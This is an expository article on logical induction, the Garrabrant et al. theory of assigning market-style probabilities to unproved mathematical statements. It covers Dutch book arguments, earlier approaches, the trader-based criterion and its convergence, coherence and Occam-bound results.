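# Logical induction: assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and why it is infeasible to run

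## Uncertainty about facts that reasoning alone could settle

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016) while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. From this requirement they derive many properties that earlier writers had wanted, and they describe an algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm is only of theoretical interest, and they call it "ultimately impractical". Philosophers and statisticians had been working on the underlying problem since at least 1950.

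Garrabrant and colleagues introduce this kind of uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs, but not what it will output. The input might depend on a coin toss she did not see, or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which she has not worked out herself.

Someone who doesn't know how a coin landed has to look to find out. This is empirical uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change after she looks. If she is instead unsure about a digit of pi, she can calculate it by hand without making any new observation of the world. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already accepts but which one has not worked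 out. Most practical problems involve both kinds.

Andrew Critch, one of the five inventors, put illustrative numbers on the difference in his slides for a talk on logical induction. They give the probability a person might reasonably hold after different amounts of thinking:

| Claim | After 1 minute | After 1 day | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-sided die shows 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
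| The die shows 7, given a snapshot | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| The 10th digit of √10 is 7 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

The snapshot is evidence that takes time to interpret, so the probability rises gradually as the person studies it. The probability for the digit of √10 falls to zero even though no evidence comes in. Critch adds that 50% would have been a worse starting answer than 10%, and asks whether some principled theory would yield that conclusion. This is difficult because whether the digit is a 7 was fixed before anyone began thinking, so the theory must explain what makes 10% a better answer than 50% until the digit is worked out.

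### Theories and proofs

Which claims reasoning can settle depends on the axioms it starts from. Logicians make this starting point explicit by fixing a formal language with an exact grammar and writing the axioms in it. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Its language can express Goldbach's conjecture and also statements like "program *prg*, given input 7, outputs 0", so a question about what a program will output counts as a question of arithmetic.

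A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. Garrabrant and colleagues use only one rule, modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". One rule is enough because they count the general laws of logic among the axioms. A program can check whether a proof is valid, so a program can also go through all possible proofs in order of length and print every theorem it finds.

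A program that lists the theorems of a formal system will eventually print every provable sentence. But a short sentence may have an extremely long proof, and for some sentences the program never prints either the sentence or its negation. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no general method can tell these cases apart in advance. The 2016 paper "Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that must assign sensible probabilities to sentences the program has not yet printed.

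### Why standard probability leaves no room for the doubt

Probability theory looks like the obvious tool for this job, and it breaks almost at once. Suppose A implies B. Then B can be true in two ways that never overlap, together with A or without it, and the probabilities of non-overlapping cases add:

Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A).

The last term is never negative, so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). This is uncontroversial in ordinary cases. For example, "she owns a dog" cannot be more probable than "she owns an animal".

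Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic. A theorem follows from any assumption, even an unrelated one, so 1+1=2 implies φ. With 1+1=2 as A and φ as B, the inequality becomes Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ). Anyone who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2.

If φ is instead false, then "not φ" is the theorem, and the same steps give it probability 1 and φ probability 0. Either way, an answer of 10% violates the laws of probability, though a sensible person would give it before doing the calculation. The answer must be 0 or 1, and she cannot tell which without computing the digit.

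This problem arises because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. A reasoner can satisfy it for one digit of pi by doing enough computation, but not for mathematics as a whole. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk on logical induction, Garriga Alonso (2018) points out that no agent that runs as a computer program can, in general, assign probability 1 to true claims and 0 to false ones.

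### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) gave a rather good argument for obeying the laws of probability, which is a reason not to drop them for mathematical claims. The argument treats a person's probability for a statement as the price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. A bookie can sell her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she were instead 40% sure of each, the bookie could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.

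A set of bets like this, each acceptable to her at her own odds but together certain to lose her money, is called a Dutch book. Violating the inequality from the last section also allows one. If A implies B and she prices A at 70 cents and B at 50, the bookie sells her A, buys B from her, and pockets 20 cents. If A is true, B is too, and the two payouts cancel. If only B is true, the bookie collects another dollar. A Dutch book can be made against anyone who violates the laws of probability, but not against someone who obeys them all.

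The argument proves too much, because "certain to lose" here means losing in every logically possible outcome. Suppose the reasoner trades tickets on φ at 10 cents, and a bookie has run the program and knows whether the digit is a 7. If it is, he buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects $1. If it isn't, he sells her a ticket that can never pay. This is a Dutch book because the digit could not have been different. A bookie who peeked at a coin would also win money, but he would not have a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) with the point that a bookie needs only one logical fact the reasoner lacks to run a Dutch book, so a reasoner who wants to be safe from all Dutch books must be logically omniscient.

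Some of these losses look worse than others. Suppose she prices "*prg* outputs 0 on input 7" and "*prg* outputs 1 on input 7" at 60 cents each. Without running the program, a bookie can sell her both tickets for $1.20, knowing that at most one will pay. Losing to him is a plain mistake in reasoning, but losing to somebody who spent a month computing digits of pi seems forgivable. Garrabrant and colleagues build on roughly this intuition and ask only for safety against bookies whose methods require little enough computation.

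Computer scientists conventionally call a procedure efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the size *n* of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. At a billion steps a second, with *n* at 100, *n*³ steps take a thousandth of a second and 2ⁿ steps take around 40 trillion years.

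Polynomial time is a crude dividing line, because it includes procedures that need *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which are too slow to be practical. In logical induction, a bookie's program is allowed time polynomial in *n* to prepare its bets for day *n*. The abridged version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), notes that the polynomial cut-off is not crucial to the definition.

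### Attempts before 2016

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this difficulty when he wrote *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). His fourth axiom gives logically equivalent propositions the same probability, and he treats anything that follows from the usual assumptions of logic and pure mathematics as certain. Any two theorems imply each other under his definition of "implies", so the axiom gives an unproved theorem the same probability as 1+1=2. Good warned that the axiom was not entirely obvious as a rule for reasonable beliefs, and he pointed ahead to a possible modification.

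He also gives an example of how a person can break the laws of probability unknowingly. A beginner at dice judges that the six faces of a die are equally likely, that the 36 results of two throws are equally likely, and that a six on the first throw makes a six on the second more likely. Each judgement might seem reasonable on its own, but together they imply that the chance of a double six is both exactly 1/36 and more than 1/36. The beginner discovers this contradiction only by multiplying the probabilities.

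Leonard Savage's work had done much to establish the betting view of probability. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with that theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

Ian Hacking answered in the same year with *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which opens with Savage's passage. He proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. The standard axiom gives every logical truth probability 1, but Hacking required this only of the truths that the person *knows* to be true. The Dutch book argument then supports only this weaker requirement, because a bookie who knows no more than she does cannot be sure of profiting from her ignorance.

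This permits a probability of 10% for a digit of pi, but it also permits nearly any other probability. She may put 99% on a 7, provided she spreads the remaining 1% over the other nine digits. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same criticism of all proposals that require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. They say these proposals leave open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Still, they describe their own approach as close to Hacking's in spirit.

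Haim Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) approached the problem from mathematical logic, studying probabilities assigned directly to the sentences of a formal language that includes the phrases "for every" and "there exists". A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and only worlds that agree with the theory and contain no contradiction count. If a total weight of 1 is distributed over these worlds in any way, the probability of a sentence is the combined weight of the worlds in which it is true. Gaifman and Snir also explained it this way in 1982. These probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and respect every logical relation between sentences. Gaifman also asked that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of "every number has property *F*", and finds that they all hold, should in the end become certain of the general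 claim.

But a theorem is true in all of those worlds, so it has probability 1 from the outset. Gaifman described the beliefs a reasoner should reach after thinking forever, but not how she should reach them or what she should believe in the meantime. Marcus Hutter and colleagues extended this approach in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) by asking what probability a new sentence should get when some others already have theirs. Their distribution has many attractive features, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a year later that no program can even approximate it.

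Philosophers of science had meanwhile run into logical omniscience through the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how a new theory can gain support from facts already known. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), proposed treating "this theory implies that fact" as a proposition that a scientist may doubt and later discover to be true. Eells found flaws in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution, but like Hacking, he wanted a weaker Dutch book condition that a reasoner with finite abilities could satisfy.

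### What a solution was supposed to do

With no agreed test of success, researchers in the field tended to list desirable properties and check which ones were compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen. The most basic is that a program should be able to compute the probabilities and keep refining them. Even this requirement rules out Hutter's distribution.

Another desideratum is Gaifman's coherence, which is required only of the beliefs the reasoner approaches as her thinking time grows without bound. Alone, coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. A reasoner could give 100% both to "*prg* outputs 0 on input 7" and to "*prg* outputs 1 on input 7", correct herself only when the program halted, and still be perfectly coherent in the limit. She should therefore also be approximately coherent along the way. Long before she can settle either claim, she should notice that the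 two exclude each other and give them probabilities that add up to at most about 100%.

When she has nothing better to go on, she should use statistical patterns. If she knows no quick way to predict far-out digits of pi, she should give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, because about a tenth of such claims are true. Critch's remark about 50% is another example, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace this goal to Savage. A related goal is calibration, which means that about 30% of the claims to which she gives 30% should turn out true. If 80% of those claims turn out true, her probabilities are not much use.

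Self-trust means that a reasoner should expect her future opinion on a hard problem to be more accurate than her present one. Mathematicians take this for granted when they work. But results by Gödel and others in the 1930s rule out strong versions of self-trust in systems of formal proof, so it was far from clear that a reasoner with beliefs about her own beliefs could trust herself without contradiction.

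Another desired property is efficiency, which means that the method should run fast enough for people to use it. Some of the seventeen desired properties conflict, so no method could satisfy them all. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy two, computability and safety from Dutch books in practice, and proved that ten more follow from these, but efficiency is not one of the ten.

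## The logical induction criterion

The logical induction criterion defines exactly what it means for an algorithm to be safe from Dutch books in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues state it in terms of a stock market run by the reasoner, where shares replace the $1 tickets of the Dutch book argument. Each day she lists a price for every sentence, and she must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. Her market satisfies the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

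### Daily prices and published theorems

Formally, a market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., one for each day. Each list assigns every sentence of the formal language a rational number from 0 to 1. If P₅(φ) = 0.75, a share of φ costs 75 cents on day 5, which represents 75% confidence in φ. The definition puts no other restriction on the prices, so without the logical induction criterion, a market could price φ and "not φ" at 90 cents each, or leave 1+1=2 at 50 cents forever.

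Garrabrant and colleagues compare the price lists to a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills it in one column at a time. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more effort. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to count a much longer row of ones to know whether its sum is even. The spreadsheet records how confident they were before counting.

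A deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a computable procedure that publishes a growing finite list of sentences. Dₙ is the list on day *n*, and sentences are never removed. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In the abridged paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner's goal as anticipating what the process will prove or disprove well before it does so.

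### Plausible worlds

On any day, most sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so the value of a share depends on whether its sentence turns out to be true. A world, as in Gaifman's work, assigns true or false to every sentence, but here the term also includes assignments that contradict the theory or themselves. A world is plausible on day *n* if it respects the Boolean connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if ... then") and makes every sentence in Dₙ true.

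Respecting the connectives is a weak requirement. Every sentence breaks down into prime sentences, which are equations like 1+1=2 and statements that begin "there exists". A "there exists" statement is not broken down further, even if it has an "and" inside it. A world may give the prime sentences any truth values, and those values determine the truth values of all other sentences. If a world makes A true and B false, it has to make "A and B" false and "A or B" true. So some plausible worlds make 1+1=2 false until the process publishes something that settles it.

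The earlier claims "*prg* outputs 0 on input 7" and "*prg* outputs 1 on input 7" exclude each other because of how programs and numbers work, but you can't detect the conflict from the logical connectives alone. A world that makes both true therefore stays plausible until the process publishes enough to rule it out, for instance the sentence "not both". A world that makes both φ and "not φ" true is never plausible, because the connectives are enough to rule it out.

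A reasoner can check whether a world is consistent with the connectives and a finite list of published sentences. She writes down the prime sentences involved, goes through every combination of true and false, and crosses out those that make a published sentence false. Three prime sentences give eight combinations. A world is infinite, but a portfolio contains only finitely many sentences, so she needs to check only a finite part of the world. Requiring worlds to be consistent with the whole theory from the start would bring back the old difficulty, because no program can tell in general whether a set of assumptions will eventually lead to a contradiction in arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a limited reasoner can check about as much as the finite list requires and no more.

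The procedure is mechanical but can be slow, since each additional prime sentence doubles the number of combinations. In a comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, a reader sketches why a shortcut is unlikely. Take *n* compound claims and offer a ticket on each that costs $1 and pays $(*n*+1) if the claim is true. Buying all the tickets costs $*n*, so the buyer profits if at least one claim is true and loses everything otherwise. To know whether she is certain to profit, she must know whether every combination makes at least one claim true, and nobody has a polynomial-time method for that. The criterion avoids this problem because it values a portfolio by the plausible worlds, even if the trader's program could not have computed that value.

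As the process publishes more sentences, it eliminates more worlds. If the process is complete for a theory, the worlds that are never eliminated are exactly those consistent with the theory. For arithmetic, the process must also publish the logical laws that govern "for every" and "there exists", since the definition of plausibility covers only connectives such as "and" and "not".

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a similar test for ordinary Dutch books. A person is incoherent, on this proposal, if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. Plausible worlds also leave the meaning of the claims open, apart from the connectives and whatever the process has published.

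### Traders and their orders

A trader's order for one day lists how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, together with the cash this costs or brings in. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30. Buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ costs 60 cents net, and Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole transaction as

−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

Every order is worth exactly zero at the prices on the day it is placed, so a trader makes money only if the shares turn out to be worth something other than their price.

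"Logical Induction" describes a trader that applies basic arithmetic and treats the market's price for Goldbach's conjecture as too high. It buys four shares of 1+1=2 at 90 cents, sells three shares of 1+1≠2 at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, paying a net $2.47. Once the process has published 1+1=2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. Its profit is then $1.53 in worlds where the conjecture is false and 53 cents in worlds where it is true.

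The quantities in an order can depend on prices. On day *n*, the trader's program receives the number *n* and has time polynomial in *n* to write a trading strategy, which is a set of formulas that calculate quantities from prices on any day up to and including day *n*. A trader is a sequence of these strategies, one per day. It has no starting capital and no credit limit.

The formulas may use only these ingredients:

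- the price of any sentence on any day so far
- rational numbers
- addition and multiplication
- the larger of two quantities
- a "safe" reciprocal, 1/max(1, *x*)

These operations also give subtraction, absolute value, the smaller of two quantities, and division by anything that stays above a fixed positive number. An ordinary reciprocal grows without bound as *x* approaches zero from above, but the safe version never divides by less than 1. The list does not include instructions of the form "if the price is below 50 cents, buy a share". The nearest substitute is a ramp, such as a formula that buys nothing at 50 cents or above, one share at 40 cents or below, and a fraction of a share in between.

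A useful strategy can be very simple. In one of the paper's examples, a trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 45, the trader buys a twentieth of a share of φ and sells a twentieth of a share of "not not φ". The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps a quarter of a cent. This is arbitrage, a profit from mismatched prices that doesn't depend on which outcome is true. The trader uses only the two prices, so it doesn't have to interpret φ or estimate whether φ is true.

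### Why orders must be continuous in the prices

Every ingredient on the list is continuous, so a small enough change in prices can change the order only slightly. Without this restriction, no market could satisfy the criterion.

A market is a computation, and arithmetic can describe computations, so some arithmetical sentences are about the market's own prices. One such sentence, χ, is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. If χ costs 40 cents that day, it is true, and a buyer makes 60 cents per share. If it costs 70 cents, it is false, and a seller makes 70 cents per share.

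Suppose a trader switches abruptly at 50 cents, buying one share of χ if the price is lower and selling one share otherwise. It makes at least 50 cents whatever the price is, and risks at most 50 cents while the bet is open. Each day has a new sentence of this kind, so a trader that waits for each bet to settle before placing the next would make at least 50 cents repeatedly, from any market, and never have more than 50 cents at risk.

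A continuous trader cannot follow this rule, because if it buys at one price and sells at another, it must do neither at some price in between. Suppose it buys five shares of χ for each dollar the price is below 50 cents, and sells at the same rate when the price is above 50 cents. It buys half a share at 40 cents, a twentieth of a share at 49 cents, and none at 50 cents, so a market that prices χ at 50 cents loses nothing to this trader.

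Continuity also guarantees that suitable prices exist each day, which the algorithm for constructing a logical inductor relies on. The algorithm sets prices in response to the traders' orders, but those orders depend on the same prices. If orders could jump abruptly as prices changed, there might be no prices that fit the orders they produce.

"Logical Induction" interprets the continuity restriction as saying that traders see prices only to finite precision. At exactly 50 cents, χ is false, and a trader who could read the price exactly would sell. Slightly below 50 cents, χ is true and selling loses money, but a continuous trader cannot respond in opposite ways to two prices that close together. This seems a fair limitation for reasoners whose measurements are never exact, but the main reason for it here is that the theory needs it.

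### What it means to exploit a market

Let Tᵢ(P) be the trader's order on day *i*, with the market's prices filled in. Adding up the orders to day *n* gives the trader's total holdings of cash and shares. For a world W, write W(holdings) for what those holdings are worth if each share pays $1 when W makes its sentence true and nothing otherwise. A trader exploits the market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of numbers

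{ W(T₁(P) + T₂(P) + ... + Tₙ(P)) : *n* ≥ 1, W plausible on day *n* }

is bounded below but not bounded above.

The set contains the trader's net worth on every day, as valued in each world that is plausible on that day. "Bounded below" means that there is some fixed sum, say $1,000, that the trader's losses never exceed on any day, in any world plausible on that day. "Not bounded above" means that for every sum, the trader's gains exceed it on some day, in some world plausible on that day. If the process eliminates a world on day 50, that world is excluded from valuations from day 50 onwards, but its earlier valuations remain in the set.

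Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the process first publishes 1+1=2 on day 10:

| Day | Paid so far | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

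Until day 10, some plausible worlds make the sentence false, and the shares are worthless in those worlds. From day 10 on, every plausible world makes it true, so each share the trader owns is worth $1 and each new one adds 50 cents of profit. The trader is never down by more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If the theorem had appeared on day *t* instead, the trader would have put at most $*t*/2 at risk.

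The definition requires only that the trader's risk have some limit, however large, so a trader that goes a billion dollars into debt before its first profit still exploits the market if its profits then grow without limit. A market that loses a billion dollars to a trader and then stops losing has not been exploited by it.

The paper's other example shows why a trader's holdings are valued by plausible worlds rather than cash payouts. Let A and B be sentences that arithmetic can't prove, although it can prove "A or B". A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 total. At first, some plausible worlds make both sentences false, and the trader is down $5 in those worlds. Once the process publishes "A or B", every remaining world makes at least one of the sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is up by at least $5.

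Neither A nor B ever appears on the published list, so a market that paid out only on published sentences would never pay this trader anything. Yet a reasoner who sells A and B for a total of 50 cents, after learning that one of them must be true, is plainly making a mistake. A single purchase doesn't exploit the market, because the profit is limited to $5. But if the prices stay where they are, the trader can exploit the market by buying repeatedly, since its profit then grows without limit.

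A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor and prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

### How this differs from the Dutch book condition

The classical condition counts losses over the logically possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* tabulates these outcomes for bets on two mutually exclusive claims, with no row in which both are true.

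A reasoner who paid $1.20 for tickets on "*prg* outputs 0" and "*prg* outputs 1" would collect $2 in a row where both claims are true, and finish 80 cents ahead. For a logical inductor, that row stays in the table until the deductive process has produced something that rules it out. Until then, her bets are not a sure loss, even though she would lose money in every consistent outcome.

The criterion also restricts betting to traders that run in polynomial time, but that restriction would achieve little alone. A program can contain a mathematical fact without computing it, so for every theorem, however hard to prove, there is an efficient trader that buys one share of it on day 1 and never trades again. If the criterion forbade any sure profit by an efficient trader, the reasoner would have to price every theorem at $1 on the first day, and so would again have to be logically omniscient.

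Requiring unlimited profit removes this problem. A trader that knows one theorem and buys one share can make at most $1. A trader can make unlimited profit only if the market repeats an old mistake forever or keeps making new ones that the trader's program can find. A market can therefore misprice any particular claim for any finite time and still satisfy the criterion, as long as it doesn't make errors that an efficient trader could exploit forever. The criterion sets no deadline for correcting such errors.

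The limit on risk is just as necessary. Suppose the process never settles a certain sentence, and one trader buys a share of it every day while another sells one. Each day, the buyer gains $1 minus the price in worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains the price in worlds where it is false. These gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one trader has unlimited plausible gains, whatever the market does. Without the limit on risk, every market would therefore fail the criterion. At a steady price of 50 cents, both traders also have unlimited plausible losses, so neither exploits the market.

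Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weakening of the Dutch book condition, but it is stricter in one respect, because a trader can exploit a market without ever being certain of a profit. Suppose the process never proves or disproves φ, and the price of φ starts at 50 cents and halves every day. A trader that buys one share each day spends less than $1 in total. It loses that money in worlds where φ is false, but its gains grow without limit in worlds where φ is true, and both kinds of world stay plausible forever. The logical induction criterion therefore forbids these prices, although the classical condition allows them on any single day if the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to $1.

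### Which parts of the definition are conventional

The criterion limits traders to polynomial time for convenience. Polynomial-time programs can call one another and still run in polynomial time, which is useful because many of the proofs use traders that recompute all their past orders before placing a new one. According to the paper, a stricter limit, such as *n*² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The limit doesn't apply to the market, which must be computable but can take any amount of time to produce each day's prices.

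Garrabrant and colleagues also call their list of permitted operations somewhat arbitrary. They needed formulas that are continuous, short enough to write down in polynomial time, and rich enough to detect many kinds of mispricing. Other lists would also meet those needs, but they say that something like continuity is strictly necessary for the market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

The claims don't have to be mathematical. The definitions require only basic claims that can be true or false, logical connectives, and a process that publishes facts about those claims over time. The claims could be about pixels in a webcam feed. They could also be about both pixels and numbers, and the same market would then have to predict both.

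## What the probabilities converge to

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for each sentence φ, a logical inductor's prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), ... converge to a single number, P∞(φ), which is the market's limiting belief about φ. The prices converge even though the logical induction criterion lets the market change them every day and sets no deadline for correcting an error. The limit exists even if the deductive process never proves or refutes φ.

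### Why every price settles

If a price never settles, it must keep crossing some gap. Suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price next rises above 60 cents, and repeat. Each cycle earns at least 20 cents, and the trader is never down by more than 40 cents. Its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. The same argument works for any other gap.

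The trader only compares today's price with the two levels, which are constants in its program, so it doesn't have to predict when the swings will come. Nobody needs to know the right levels in advance either, because the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including the one that uses them.

This trader switches abruptly at 40 and 60 cents, which the continuity rule forbids. The version in the proof buys and sells gradually. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns a full share by 40, then starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Its guaranteed profit falls to 10 cents a cycle, which is still enough for the proof.

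The trader in the proof also has to limit how much it risks, so it never owns more than one share. If it bought a share every day the price was low, it might collect 10 shares in the first low period, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after that. It would profit on each batch, but the amount at risk would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

### Why the settled prices are coherent

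Convergence alone would allow a market to settle at 50 cents for every sentence. To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues use a result from Gaifman's 1964 paper, which shows that prices are coherent if they meet three conditions:

- every theorem has probability 1
- every sentence that the theory refutes has probability 0
- if the theory proves that A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B

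If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day, as in the earlier example of 1+1=2 at 50 cents. It would start buying once the theorem is true in every plausible world and the price stays below 91 cents. If a refuted sentence's price settled above zero, a trader could sell it every day.

For the third condition, suppose A settles at 30 cents, B at 40 and "A or B" at 80. Once the process has published enough to show that A and B can't both be true, a trader can buy one share each of A and B for 70 cents in total and sell a share of "A or B" for 80. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps about 10 cents a day. If "A or B" costs less than A and B together, the trader buys "A or B" and sells the other two.

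The limiting beliefs therefore have the form Gaifman described, a total weight of 1 spread over the worlds consistent with the theory. If A provably implies B, then P∞(A) ≤ P∞(B), even if the theory settles neither. The same inequality made a digit of pi as certain as 1+1=2, but here it applies only to the limiting prices, which the reasoner may never reach.

Garrabrant and colleagues noted in 2016 that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 is also coherent in the limit. They argued for their own approach mainly on the basis of how good its prices are before the limit.

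### Sentences that no proof will settle

Coherence requires the limiting price to be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refuted sentence. It constrains independent sentences, which the theory neither proves nor refutes, much less. A coherent reasoner could give an independent sentence probability 0 or 1, but no evidence could then change that probability through Bayes' theorem. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving these extremes for logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

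The limiting beliefs of a logical inductor obey Cromwell's rule. If the theory doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if it doesn't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. The prices on any particular day can break the rule, because changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its prices on day 23 to zero.

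The proof uses a trader with a budget of $1. It buys one share of φ when the price falls to 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on:

| Price has fallen to | Shares held | Most it can have spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2 | $0.75 |
| 1/8 | 3 | $0.875 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | $0.999 |

If the price sinks towards zero, the trader buys an unlimited number of shares for at most $1 in total. Because the theory doesn't refute φ, the trader exploits the market in the same way as the earlier one that bought a share a day while the price halved daily. The price can fall arbitrarily slowly, because the trader waits for it to reach the next level. If the price stops at 3 cents, the trader stops at five shares and the market has lost very little. A similar argument, using a trader that sells shares as the price climbs towards $1, proves the other half.

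Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a set of sentences, and the sentences are jointly consistent with the theory, then the limiting beliefs give a positive probability to all of them being true together. For infinite sets, this is stronger than non-dogmatism about single sentences. For example, suppose a market begins with pure logic and a symbol ∈ to which no axiom gives a meaning. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms, which together would make ∈ mean "is a member of". If the market priced each axiom at 50 cents and treated them as independent, like coin tosses, each would have a positive probability, but the probability that they all hold would be zero. The theorem rules this out in the limit.

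They also prove a minimum for each sentence, which depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print φ. There is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't prove φ.

These are the Occam bounds, named after the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. Each extra bit of complexity halves the guaranteed minimum, so a sentence that takes 20 bits to specify ends up with a probability of at least about a millionth of C. The bounds are loose, because C may be tiny and a complicated sentence may still end up with a high probability.

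### Matching Solomonoff's predictor

The best-known theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, also favors simplicity. It predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. M(σ) is the probability that a general-purpose computer's output begins with the string σ when its program is a series of random coin tosses. A particular program of *k* bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), so strings that short programs can print get most of the probability. A string of a million zeros is far more probable than a particular string of a million bits with no pattern. To predict what follows σ, one compares M(σ followed by 0) with M(σ followed by 1).

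M is called the universal semimeasure. It is only a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of σ's two continuations can add up to less than M(σ). M predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a constant amount of error, but no program can compute M. Solomonoff's theory also assumes logical omniscience.

To compare a logical inductor with M, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... about which the theory has no axioms. Each stands for one bit of an unknown sequence. The limiting probability of the string 01101, for example, is the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". They prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string σ,

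P∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

The limiting beliefs, P∞, are said to dominate M, meaning that they assign every bit string at least C times the probability M does, where the constant C doesn't shrink as the string gets longer. If C were 1/1,000, P∞ would assign any million-bit sequence at least a thousandth of the probability M does. Spread over a million predictions, that factor of 1,000 is a very small disadvantage. The limiting beliefs can therefore be used to learn from observations as well as from proofs, although the criterion doesn't mention observations.

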